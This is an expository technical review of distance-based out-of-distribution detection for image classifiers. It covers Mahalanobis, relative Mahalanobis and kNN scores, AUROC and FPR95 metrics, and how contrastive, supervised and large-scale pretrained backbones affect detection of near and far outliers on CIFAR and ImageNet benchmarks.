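# Pretrained and self-supervised features for distance-based novelty detection

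## How distances in a feature space flag unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs of a kind that a machine-learning system was not trained on. Some research communities call it novelty detection, anomaly detection or open set recognition. The usual test case is an image classifier, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and then picks one label from a fixed set. A distance-based detector compares the features of a new picture with those of pictures from the known classes, and flags the new picture if it is too far away. The distance formulas are simple, and one dates from 1936, but the source of the features has changed. They now often come from a backbone (the network that produces the features) that its makers trained in advance on millions or even billions of general images.

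CIFAR-100 is a standard collection of small color photographs in 100 classes, which include leopard but not cat. Given a photograph of a cat, a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 cannot answer "none of these", because its last step, the softmax function, spreads a total probability of 100% over the 100 classes. A classifier's reported confidence can be high even when the input is meaningless. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. A safer system would abstain on unfamiliar inputs and pass them to someone else. In medical diagnosis, the application that Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) have in mind in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that would be a human expert.

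### Known data, near outliers and far outliers

In-distribution (ID) data is the kind of data the system should handle, here pictures of the 100 classes. All other data is out-of-distribution (OOD), and individual OOD inputs are called outliers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used benchmark suite, points out that earlier work had not formally defined OOD and provides a definition. Roughly, a source of data is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the ID source has almost none. The probability covers pictures and labels jointly, so whether an input is ID depends on its class. A blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier trained to recognize dogs. Other applications may use different criteria. Winkens and colleagues allow that unusual lighting or an unusual camera position could also make an input unfamiliar.

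Some outliers are much harder to detect than others, so Winkens and colleagues separated near-OOD data, which resembles the known classes, from far-OOD data, which does not. For a diagnostic system, a patient with an unusual combination of diseases is a near outlier, and is more common in clinics than a far outlier such as the output of a broken sensor.

When CIFAR-100 is the known dataset, the standard near outliers come from CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten other classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. The standard far outliers come from SVHN, a dataset of street-view photographs of house numbers. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) uses these two tests to explain the terms "near" and "far", and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still groups the datasets the same way. By convention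 the known dataset comes first, so "CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10" means that CIFAR-100 is known.

The CIFAR-10 test is hard because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, both CIFAR datasets come from one larger collection, Tiny Images. The pictures share a format and a photographic style, so a detector has to rely almost entirely on their content. House numbers differ from CIFAR-100 in both content and style. In 2021, Fort and colleagues reported the best published results as close to 99% for house numbers and around 85% for CIFAR-10, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

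The nearness of outliers to the known classes can be measured. Winkens and colleagues trained five classifiers on the known and outlier classes together, tested them on new outliers, and took the logarithm of the average probability they gave the known classes, so higher scores mean nearer outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset, CIFAR-10 images score between −4.5 and −2.6, depending on their class. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, house numbers score between −12.1 and −7.6, while CIFAR-100 images have a wider range, from −7.4 to −0.8. CIFAR-100 includes leopards, which resemble CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, but also oranges and oak trees, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10. Using CIFAR-100 as the outliers therefore mixes near and far cases, and results tend to be higher than in the reverse direction.

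On ImageNet, a much larger dataset whose usual version has 1,000 classes, the known classes are so varied that similarity in meaning no longer separates near outliers from far ones. Zhang and colleagues instead call an outlier dataset near if existing detectors do badly on it. Benchmarks can also suffer from ID contamination, where a test set that should hold only outliers also contains objects from known classes. A good detector correctly accepts these objects, but doing so lowers its score. Tiny ImageNet, another source of near outliers for CIFAR-100, has 10,000 test pictures. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the suite, removed 2,502 of them because their content overlapped with CIFAR-100 classes.

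### Turning features into a score

Every detector here gives each picture a single score. In this report, a higher score means a more unusual picture. Several of the papers flip the sign, which makes no substantive difference.

The baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel doesn't use distance. It takes the classifier's probability for its top class, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and treats a low value as a warning that the input may be unfamiliar. MSP is a misleading measure of confidence, as the random noise showed, but it can still be used for detection because it tends to be lower for outliers than for pictures the classifier gets right.

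Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved the test into feature space. Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of training picture $i$, normally the output of the last layer before the labels, and let $y_i$ be the class of that picture. Each known class $c$, with $N_c$ training pictures, gets its own mean, and all classes share one covariance matrix, which records how the features spread around those means:

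$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i-\mu_{y_i})(z_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new feature vector $z$ to class $c$ is

$$\mathrm{MD}_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

and the class-conditional score is the smallest of these values over all classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the same quantity as a sum, $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$. Here $l_d$ is how far the point lies from the mean along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the data along that direction. A step in a direction where the data hardly varies costs a lot, and a step in a direction of wide variation costs little.

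One reason to share a single covariance matrix across classes is practical. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, while a ResNet-18, a small and common convolutional network, produces 512 features. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse. Lee and colleagues also had a theoretical reason. If each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, Bayes' rule yields class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. But softmax probabilities don't imply Gaussian features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard normality test on the features of each class, and the features failed it.

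The score can work regardless. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as outliers, Lee and colleagues measured 93.92% for the Mahalanobis score and 89.88% for MSP, on the same scale where 50% is guessing. In the same setting Kamoi and Kobayashi got 89.33% from ordinary Euclidean distance, so the scaling by variance was worth more than four points. They also tried a version that ignores the class labels. It fits a single mean $\mu_0$ and a single covariance $\Sigma_0$ to all ID training features and uses

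$$\mathrm{MD}_0(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0)$$

This label-free distance, which they call marginal, also reached 93.92%.

House numbers are far outliers, though. For near ones, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting the label-free distance from the class-conditional one:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(z) = \mathrm{MD}_c(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

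The score is again the smallest value over the classes. This relative Mahalanobis distance amounts to a likelihood ratio. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is $-\tfrac12$ times the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so $\log p_c(z) - \log p_0(z)$ equals $-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{RMD}_c(z)$ plus a constant that is the same for every picture and class. The score therefore compares how well the best-fitting class Gaussian and a "background" Gaussian over all known data fit the features.

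As a two-dimensional example, consider a class with mean (0,0) and variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (2,0) and (0,2) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is ordinary for the class because two units is only one standard deviation along the first axis, while it is four along the second. If a background Gaussian is also centered at (0,0), with variance 4 along both axes, both points are at squared distance 1 from it. Subtracting this background distance from the class distances leaves 0 and 15.

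| Point | Ordinary distance | Squared distance to class | Squared distance to background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,2) | 2 | 16 | 1 | 15 |

The effect of the subtraction along each axis depends on how far the class means spread, because the background variance equals the variance within classes plus the variance between the class means. Along the first axis, the background and within-class variances are both 4, so the class means coincide and the axis, which carries no information about class, drops out of the relative score. Along the second axis, the class means have variance 3.75, and the axis keeps nearly all its weight. If the background variance there had also been 0.25, the point (0,2) would have scored 16 − 16 = 0. Relative distance therefore leaves out directions along which the known classes do not differ. This helps when near outliers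 do not differ along them either, but it hurts detection of an outlier that stands out only along such a direction.

Sun and colleagues do without Gaussians altogether. Their k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) score first divides each feature vector by its length, $\hat z = z/\lVert z\rVert$, so that only its direction matters. It then measures the distance from the new picture to its k-th closest training picture:

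$$r_k(\hat z) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert$$

For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so ranking by distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine similarity. Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The method needs neither labels nor a matrix inverse, but it has to store the features of every training image. Mueller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the length of a feature vector also distorts Mahalanobis scores, and that normalizing it improves them.

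### From a score to an abstention

The system abstains if an input's score is at or above a threshold $\lambda$ and otherwise gives its label. Sun and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that a high share of ID pictures, typically 95%, passes. This requires only known data. One scores some held-out ID pictures and puts the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. The system will then abstain on about 500 of 10,000 new ID pictures.

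FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of outliers that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID pictures. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher (more unusual) score than a random ID picture. If two outliers score 3 and 9 and two ID pictures score 1 and 4, the outlier has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. The percentages quoted so far for detectors are all AUROCs.

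A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, MSP had an AUROC of 89.88%, yet it detected only 32.47% of the house numbers when 95% of ID pictures passed, an FPR95 of 67.53%. Two in three house numbers would have received a label such as "frog" or "ship". Neither measure accounts for how rare outliers are in practice. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers and FPR95 is 30%, the system flags 70 outliers and 495 ordinary inputs, so seven in eight of its alarms are false.

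FPR95 also has two definitions. Sun and colleagues treat ID pictures as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID pictures a system rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same under both conventions. *RankOOD* (2025) lists an AUROC of 80.27% and an FPR95 of 54.80% for MSP on the near outliers of CIFAR-100. The AUROC matches that of Zhang and colleagues to the last digit, so the FPR95 presumably follows their convention too. If so, MSP would have to reject more than half of the ID pictures to catch 95% of the near outliers.

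### How backbones are trained and used

All the distances use the backbone's features unchanged. If the backbone maps an unfamiliar image to the same point as a familiar one, no distance formula can tell them apart, so how the backbone is trained matters a good deal.

Supervised pretraining adjusts a network until its softmax output matches human labels. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) compares 25 backbones, and the supervised ones were trained on ImageNet (1.28 million images in 1,000 classes) or ImageNet-21K (14 million images in about 21,000 classes). Winkens and colleagues argue that this kind of training gives a network no incentive to keep information beyond what separates the labeled classes. In their example, each point has two coordinates and the label depends only on the first.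 A supervised network can ignore the second coordinate, in which case an outlier that differs only in that coordinate gets the same features as known data.

Contrastive training does not need labels. In SimCLR, the version Winkens and colleagues build on, each picture yields two altered copies through random cropping, recoloring and the like. Training pulls the two copies together in feature space and pushes all other pictures away. For copies with embeddings $u$ and $v$, the loss to minimize is

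$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u,v)/\tau)}{\sum_{w}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u,w)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences, and $w$ runs over $v$ and the copies of every other picture in the batch. To make the loss small, the network has to tell apart even two pictures of the same class, so it can't throw away whatever the labels don't require. In the two-coordinate example, contrastive training raised AUROC from 0.67 to 1.00. A supervised variant, which Sun and colleagues use, treats all pictures of one class as matching.

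DINO, a self-distillation method, also trains without labels, but it doesn't push the features of different pictures apart. A student network receives one crop of a picture and is trained to match a teacher network's output for another crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Masked-image training hides patches of a picture and trains the network to predict what they contained. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) includes two model families of this type, BEiTv2 and EVA02, in its comparison. Both are trained to predict a compact description of the hidden patch derived from a CLIP model, so CLIP's training data can influence their features even if their own training pictures come only from ImageNet.

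CLIP applies contrastive learning to pictures and text. One network encodes images, another encodes captions, and training pulls each picture towards its own caption and away from the others. The original CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Later, similar models used LAION-2B, which has 2 billion pairs, or 40,000 for every training picture in CIFAR-100. Many of these backbones are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another.

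A detector can use a pretrained backbone in several ways. One is to keep the backbone's weights frozen, extract features from images of the known classes, and either fit means and covariances to those features or store them as neighbors for scoring new images. Ren and colleagues point out that MSP is unavailable in this setting because the network has never learned to output probabilities for the known classes. Linear probing adds this ability by training a single linear layer on the frozen features. For 100 classes and the 768 features of a ViT-B/16, a common mid-sized vision transformer, the layer has 76,900 weights. Fine-tuning continues training the whole network on the known classes, which for a ViT-B/16 means 86 million weights. This training changes the features themselves, so results after fine-tuning reflect both the pretraining and these changes. Janiak and colleagues find that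 the same Mahalanobis detector can do well on one backbone and fail on another, and that performance varies with both pretraining data and fine-tuning.

### Three explanations for the gains

Distances between features from a network trained only on CIFAR-100 offer little benefit for detecting near outliers. With a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 58.69% for the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance and 80.15% for the relative one, compared with 80.27% for maximum softmax probability (MSP). Fort and colleagues reached 96% against CIFAR-10 with the class-conditional distance, using a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The formula was the same, so the improvement must come from the features.

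Winkens and colleagues' explanation is that some training methods produce better representations, which preserve more of what a picture shows, so distances can reflect differences that a narrower network would have erased. Fort and colleagues similarly suggest that large-scale pretraining makes a classifier less prone to shortcut learning, meaning reliance on a superficial cue that happens to predict the label. If the training method matters most, changing it while holding the pictures fixed should improve detection, including for kinds of outliers that the pretraining data never contained.

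The data-scale explanation attributes good detection to the number and variety of pretraining images. If it is right, detection should improve as the pretraining set grows and the training method stays the same, while a clever method trained on only 50,000 images should improve detection little. Removing any one class from a large set should also barely affect detection. Comparisons of released models rarely separate scale from method. For example, a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images and a DINO model trained on 1.28 million unlabeled images differ in both.

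Pretrained features may perform well partly because the pretraining data contained the test outliers, or pictures and classes like them. The detector can benefit from this overlap even if it is never told which classes are outliers. If a network learned "truck" as one of its 21,000 labels, training has gathered trucks into a region of their own, far from the CIFAR-100 classes. SSB-hard, a set of near outliers for ImageNet, consists of 49,000 pictures from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the dataset on which many backbones trained. ImageNet-O, another common test, also draws on ImageNet-21K.

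Benchmark designers guard against this problem in a related case, where detectors train on sample outliers. Zhang and colleagues require that the classes of those outliers never appear in the test set. The first version of their benchmark allowed this overlap, which they say silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Their protocol also has classifiers train on in-distribution (ID) images, but it exempts foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2 (a larger successor to DINO), whose pretraining data the benchmark does not control.

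If overlap explains the gains, they should be concentrated on outlier classes that occur in the pretraining data, and retraining without those classes should reduce them. The gains should also be small on medical scans and other material that web collections seldom contain, but this is weaker evidence because a large set of web photographs might lack the relevant variety to help with medical scans, regardless of overlap. Removing classes is a better test because taking a few out of 21,000 leaves the scale almost unchanged. However, it also removes other useful information, since a network trained without trucks has lost material from which it could have learned to tell vehicles apart.

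## Experiments that change the training objective and keep the data fixed

The most direct test of whether better representations improve detection is to train several networks on the same pictures and vary only the objective, the quantity that training minimizes. If every network is trained on only the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and one of them is better at flagging CIFAR-100 pictures, outside data cannot be the reason. Between 2019 and 2021 several groups ran such experiments with self-supervised objectives, and much of the later work returned to objectives that use labels. The objective clearly matters, but the reason is harder to determine because an objective can help in two ways. It can make the features record more about each picture, or it can make them group the known classes more tightly, so that an outlier is less likely to be mistaken for a member of a known class.

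### Why telling pictures apart can preserve features

SimCLR's contrastive loss is low when two altered copies of one picture are much more similar to each other than to copies of other pictures in the batch.

Take a batch of 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of ten classes, and set $\tau = 0.1$. Suppose a network sends all pictures of a class to a single point, and sends different classes in unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0. A classifier could not ask for better features, but the contrastive loss is high. A picture of a dog has similarity 1 to its own second copy and also to the 198 copies of the other 99 dogs, while the 1,800 copies from other classes have similarity 0:

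$$-\log\frac{e^{10}}{199\,e^{10}+1800}\approx 5.3$$

If the network separates the dogs too, so that every other picture has a similarity near 0, the loss almost vanishes:

$$-\log\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+1998}\approx 0.09$$

A linear classifier could label every picture correctly from either set of features, so classification training does little to favor the second. The contrastive loss falls from 5.3 to 0.09 only if the network encodes how one dog differs from another, such as its pose, its coat, or the grass or sofa behind it. Some of these features will also differ between a dog and an unfamiliar animal, so a distance computed from them can separate the two.

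This argument has gaps. The network may be able to tell the training pictures apart by their backgrounds alone, so it need not learn much about the animals. It also learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, such as overall color when the pictures are randomly recolored. Separating the dogs has a drawback too, because a region of feature space wide enough to hold many varied dogs is more likely to hold a wolf as well.

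### Rotation prediction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) obtained the first prominent fixed-data result with a simpler task. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a second output that predicts whether a picture is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They reasoned that a network may be able to recognize a zebra by its texture alone, but has to learn about shape to tell whether the zebra is upside down. Instead of a distance, their detection score combines the classifier's confidence with the network's error in predicting the four rotations, which they assumed would be larger for unfamiliar objects.

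Averaged over eight kinds of outliers, AUROC rose from 91.4% for MSP to 96.2% for the rotation network. The gain was larger for house numbers (91.9% to 98.9%) than for CIFAR-100 images (87.2% to 90.9%), which are the closest of the eight to the training data. FPR95 on CIFAR-100 hardly changed (45.9% to 44.9%). Because the rotation network uses a new score as well as new training, the comparison doesn't show how much the features themselves improved.

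A second experiment removed class labels. A network trained on images from one CIFAR-10 class had to detect images from the other nine. Training it to predict rotations and small sideways shifts gave a mean AUROC of 90.1%, while a supervised network trained to separate that class from a huge collection of other small web images reached 87.3%. On 30 ImageNet classes, the figures were 85.7% and 56.1%. The self-supervised network did better both times with less data, although the supervised network used its extra data as example outliers and not for pretraining.

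The rotation result on CIFAR-10 belongs among the fixed-data results because Hendrycks and colleagues state that they trained only on CIFAR-10. Winkens and colleagues later listed the result as relying on additional pretraining data.

### Contrastive training alongside labels

Winkens and colleagues trained a wide ResNet-50 in two stages, only on images of the known classes. The first stage minimized the contrastive loss alone for many passes through the data. The second, shorter stage minimized a weighted sum of the contrastive and classification losses. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Smoothing makes each class form a tighter cluster, whereas without it a network can keep lowering its loss by pushing features further out.

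They then removed the two components in turn. All four versions used the same architecture, image augmentations and Gaussian score, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons available. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.9 | 81.1 | 96.7 |
| Labels with smoothing | 74.1 | 90.8 | 99.2 |
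| Labels and contrastive loss | 72.1 | 90.9 | 98.8 |
| All three | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |

Contrastive training added 8.2 points on the near test in the first column. Label smoothing, which slightly changes the targets and adds no new information about the pictures, added 10.2. When smoothing was already used, the contrastive loss added another 4.2 points on that test, 2.1 on the second and 0.3 on house numbers. Richer features seem to help, but tighter clusters improved this score at least as much.

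The baseline was also weak. In the same paper, plain MSP, which needs no special training, scores 77.1% with CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, only 1.2 points below the full method. The full method's lead over MSP is larger when the datasets are swapped (92.9% against 86.4%). In that setting, contrastive training improved AUROC by 18 points on the outliers most similar to the known classes, for which the network without it was sometimes worse than guessing.

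The variation between training runs is further evidence. For each outlier, Winkens and colleagues computed the percentage of known test pictures that scored as less unusual. Over five runs that differed only in their random starting point, the standard deviation of this percentage for CIFAR-100 pictures averaged 20.7 points with labels alone and 10.6 with the full method. They suggest that training on labels picks up the features needed for near outliers only by chance. That may be right, but label smoothing alone reduced the average to 12.8 and contrastive training alone reduced it to 12.5, so the drop isn't specific to the contrastive loss.

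Contrastive training helped with some pictures but not others. One willow tree scored as more typical than nearly all real CIFAR-10 pictures under the labels-only network, but as more unusual than 75% of them after contrastive training. Pickup trucks were still hard to detect as novel because CIFAR-10 contains both automobiles and trucks. One pickup went from more unusual than 49% of CIFAR-10 pictures to more unusual than only 8%.

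### CSI and SSD: detection without labels

Two methods soon showed that contrastive features could work well for novelty detection without any labels. In SimCLR, pulling a rotated copy of a picture towards its original can make the features worse for classification. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) pushes the rotated copies away instead. Each picture in the batch appears in several shifted versions, for example at different rotations, and the loss treats each version as a different picture. The loss still pulls together two randomly cropped and recolored copies of the same version. The network also has an output that predicts which shift was applied. The shifted pictures serve as artificial outliers, and learning to separate them from the originals prepares the network to detect real ones.

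To choose the shifts, Tack and colleagues trained a plain SimCLR network and measured how well its detection score separated shifted pictures from unshifted ones. The shifts that were easiest to detect worked best as negatives. The basic score is a picture's cosine similarity to the nearest training picture, multiplied by the length of its feature vector, which tends to be greater for known data. CSI combines this score over all the shifts with the output that predicts which shift was applied.

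In one-class experiments, all using a ResNet-18, CSI reached a mean AUROC of 94.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.8% for predicting rotations and translations. On CIFAR-100, where the known class is one of the dataset's broader groups, the figures were 89.6% and 79.8%. On 30 ImageNet classes, CSI reached 91.6%, compared with 85.7% for the best version of rotation prediction. Contrasting shifted images clearly improved detection but did not make the features better for ordinary classification.

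*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) uses standard contrastive training and focuses on the distance. It trains a network without labels, scales every feature vector to length one, and clusters the training features with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centers. The score is the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any cluster, computed with that cluster's own mean and covariance. With a single cluster, this is the label-free Mahalanobis distance.

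They also showed why the scaling matters for contrastive features. With CIFAR-10 as known data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, they measured the AUROC along each principal direction of the features separately. The directions in which the known data varied most were the least useful for detection. Euclidean distance gives those directions the most weight, while Mahalanobis distance divides out their variance. This fits the drawback mentioned earlier, that telling every picture apart spreads the known data widely along some directions, where an outlier doesn't stand out.

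Sehwag and colleagues concluded that SSD performed about as well as supervised detectors, and sometimes better, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (a dataset of somewhat larger photographs) and ImageNet. *Is it all a cluster game?* (2022) partly confirmed this by reproducing the strong result of SimCLR with one cluster and Mahalanobis distance for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. In the harder reverse test, the best method was ordinary classification training with cosine similarity to clusters based on the true classes.

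### What labels add

*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) compares contrastive features learned with and without the labels of the known classes, using the same kNN score with k = 25. Labels raised AUROC from 81.97% to 90.94% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and from 58.57%, not far above guessing, to 74.31% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. If detection depended only on how rich the features are, labels should have added little to the contrastive objective and might even have hurt.

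The best-known way to add labels is supervised contrastive training, which Sehwag and colleagues used for a labeled version of their method, SSD+. Their loss replaces the single matching copy $v$ with the set $P$ of all copies that share the picture's label:

$$-\log\frac{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u,p)/\tau)}{\sum_{w}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u,w)/\tau)}$$

In the example of the 1,000 pictures, this changes which network is better. Sending all dogs to one point still gives a loss of about 5.29, but that is now almost the lowest value possible for classes of this size. Separating the dogs now gives a slightly worse loss of about 5.37. The loss therefore no longer rewards telling one dog from another, yet near outliers became easier to detect. Tighter clusters can explain that improvement, but preserved features can't. Consistent with this, *Is it all a cluster game?* found well-separated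 clusters in the features after supervised contrastive training and mostly overlapping ones after training without labels. Some finer detail probably survives, since training never reaches the exact minimum and detectors usually use the features from one stage before the layer on which the loss acts.

Sun and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance and kNN under two training objectives, with CIFAR-10 as the known data. Sun (2023) presents these experiments again in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*. After ordinary classification training, the average FPR95 was 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance and 29.15% for kNN, a gap of 8.79 points. After supervised contrastive training, kNN still had the lower average, but the gap was 5.45 points. The kNN score does not assume that each class has a Gaussian shape, so badly arranged features should harm it less. The narrower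 gap is consistent with this, although two objectives are too few to establish a pattern.

### From CIDER to the prototype methods of 2026

CSI and SSD are now baselines for newer objectives, many of which pursue tight clusters openly. CIDER, which Ming, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives each class a prototype $\mu_c$, a point that stands for the class on the sphere of unit-length features. One part of the objective pulls each picture towards the prototype of its class $y$:

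$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mu_y^\top z/\tau)}{\sum_c \exp(\mu_c^\top z/\tau)}$$

The other part pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. PALM (2024) and DMPL (2025) use several prototypes per class, since pictures of dogs, for example, may look quite different from one another. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) noticed that PALM's prototypes for different classes, such as leopards and tigers, can end up in the same place. Their method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes separately for each class and adjusts the Mahalanobis score according to how compact and well separated the prototypes are.

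The table compares these methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34. kNN+ is the kNN score on features from supervised contrastive training. The far average covers house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.62 | 83.57 | 72.28 | 87.24 |
| SSD+ | 85.91 | 67.16 | 77.80 | 82.23 |
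| kNN+ | 86.14 | 60.22 | 79.04 | 78.27 |
| CIDER | 87.21 | 46.97 | 77.19 | 77.88 |
| PALM | 92.47 | 33.41 | 79.79 | 66.48 |
| APEX | 92.91 | 29.32 | 81.01 | 63.33 |

Better objectives have improved the detection of far outliers more than near ones. From MSP to APEX, far AUROC rose by 18 points and near AUROC by less than nine. CSI and DMPL have far AUROCs of 84.83% and 90.62%. Most of the near gain came with supervised contrastive training, and several years of work on the objective and the score, from kNN+ to APEX, raised near AUROC by only two points. CIDER cut the far FPR95 of kNN+ by 13 points, but its near AUROC is lower.

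APEX also doesn't keep the data entirely fixed, because it sets the number of prototypes by clustering the training pictures in the feature space of DINOv2, a backbone pretrained on outside images. The effect appears to be small. When Peng and colleagues kept the same prototype numbers but assigned them to the wrong classes, far AUROC (before the adjustment to the score) fell only from 92.60% to 92.41%. PALM, which gives every class six prototypes without using an outside backbone to choose that number, reached 92.47%.

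### Larger pictures

Most of these experiments use 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR pictures. At that size a detector can't rely on fine detail, and the results might not carry over to ordinary photographs. In *CADet*, Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) ran a comparison on full ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet alone with a later version of SimCLR. To score a test picture, they make 50 altered copies of it and add the copies' similarity to one another to their similarity to altered copies of 300 held-out ImageNet pictures. The network has learned to match copies of familiar pictures, so both similarities should be lower for outliers.

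They applied the same score to a supervised ResNet-50 and tested Mahalanobis distance on both networks. One set of outliers was iNaturalist photographs of plant species outside ImageNet, and the other was ImageNet-O. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Score | Training | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADet | Supervised | 95.28 | 70.73 |
| CADet | Contrastive | 83.42 | 82.29 |
| Mahalanobis | Supervised | 89.48 | 80.15 |
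| Mahalanobis | Contrastive | 72.60 | 76.49 |

With the CADet score, contrastive training helped on ImageNet-O and hurt by about as much on the other test. With Mahalanobis distance, it hurt on both. The gain on ImageNet-O also overstates the benefit, because that test set was built from images that a supervised ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class, which puts a supervised ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. These results seriously weaken any claim that contrastive features are simply better for distance-based detection.

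Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that backgrounds explain the poor result on the plants. A contrastive network can use the background to match two crops of a picture, and the plants grow in surroundings that also appear in ImageNet. If so, the network did preserve more of each picture, but some of what it preserved made the outliers resemble ImageNet pictures.

### Knowledge in the alterations, and the remaining gap

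Even when the pictures are fixed, outside knowledge enters through the choice of alterations. This choice determines which differences the network is trained to ignore and, in CSI, which it is trained to treat as foreign. Rotation works well on CIFAR because photographs of animals and vehicles have a natural upright position. A microscope slide or an aerial photograph usually has none, so a rotated copy would look ordinary. Recoloring has a similar drawback when a fruit or a rash is unusual because of its color. Guille-Escuret and colleagues propose adding background changes to the alterations, and accept that the detector would then miss outliers that are unusual only in their background.

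Network size also interacts with the objective. Winkens and colleagues needed a larger network than was usual at the time to hold the additional features, and *Is it all a cluster game?* reports much lower AUROCs overall for a ResNet-18 than for a ResNet-50. Guille-Escuret and colleagues did not test larger architectures because contrastive training takes a lot of compute, and they considered their ResNet-50's accuracy too low for practical use.

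The largest open question is whether a better objective can close the gap to pretrained models. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the combined objective of Winkens and colleagues reached 78.3%, while the pretrained transformer of Fort and colleagues reached 96%. The two systems differ in architecture as well as in data, so we can't attribute all 18 points to the pretraining images. But the gap is more than four times the gain from adding the contrastive loss to label smoothing, and no objective in these experiments has come close to eliminating it with only CIFAR-100's 50,000 images.

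## Pretrained transformers fine-tuned on the known classes

In 2021, Fort and colleagues abruptly narrowed the gap that better training objectives had left. They started from a network already trained on 14 million other images, kept the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, and used an ordinary classification loss. Their experiments supported using pretraining for near-outlier detection but varied several things at once, so it is hard to say what the pretraining itself contributed.

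### The recipe and its results

Fort and colleagues started with a ViT-B/16 pretrained to predict ImageNet-21K labels and fine-tuned the whole network to predict the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They left out the usual data augmentation because they found that it made the features worse. They then scored each test image by its class-conditional Mahalanobis distance from the CIFAR-100 training images. They used CIFAR-10 images only for testing.

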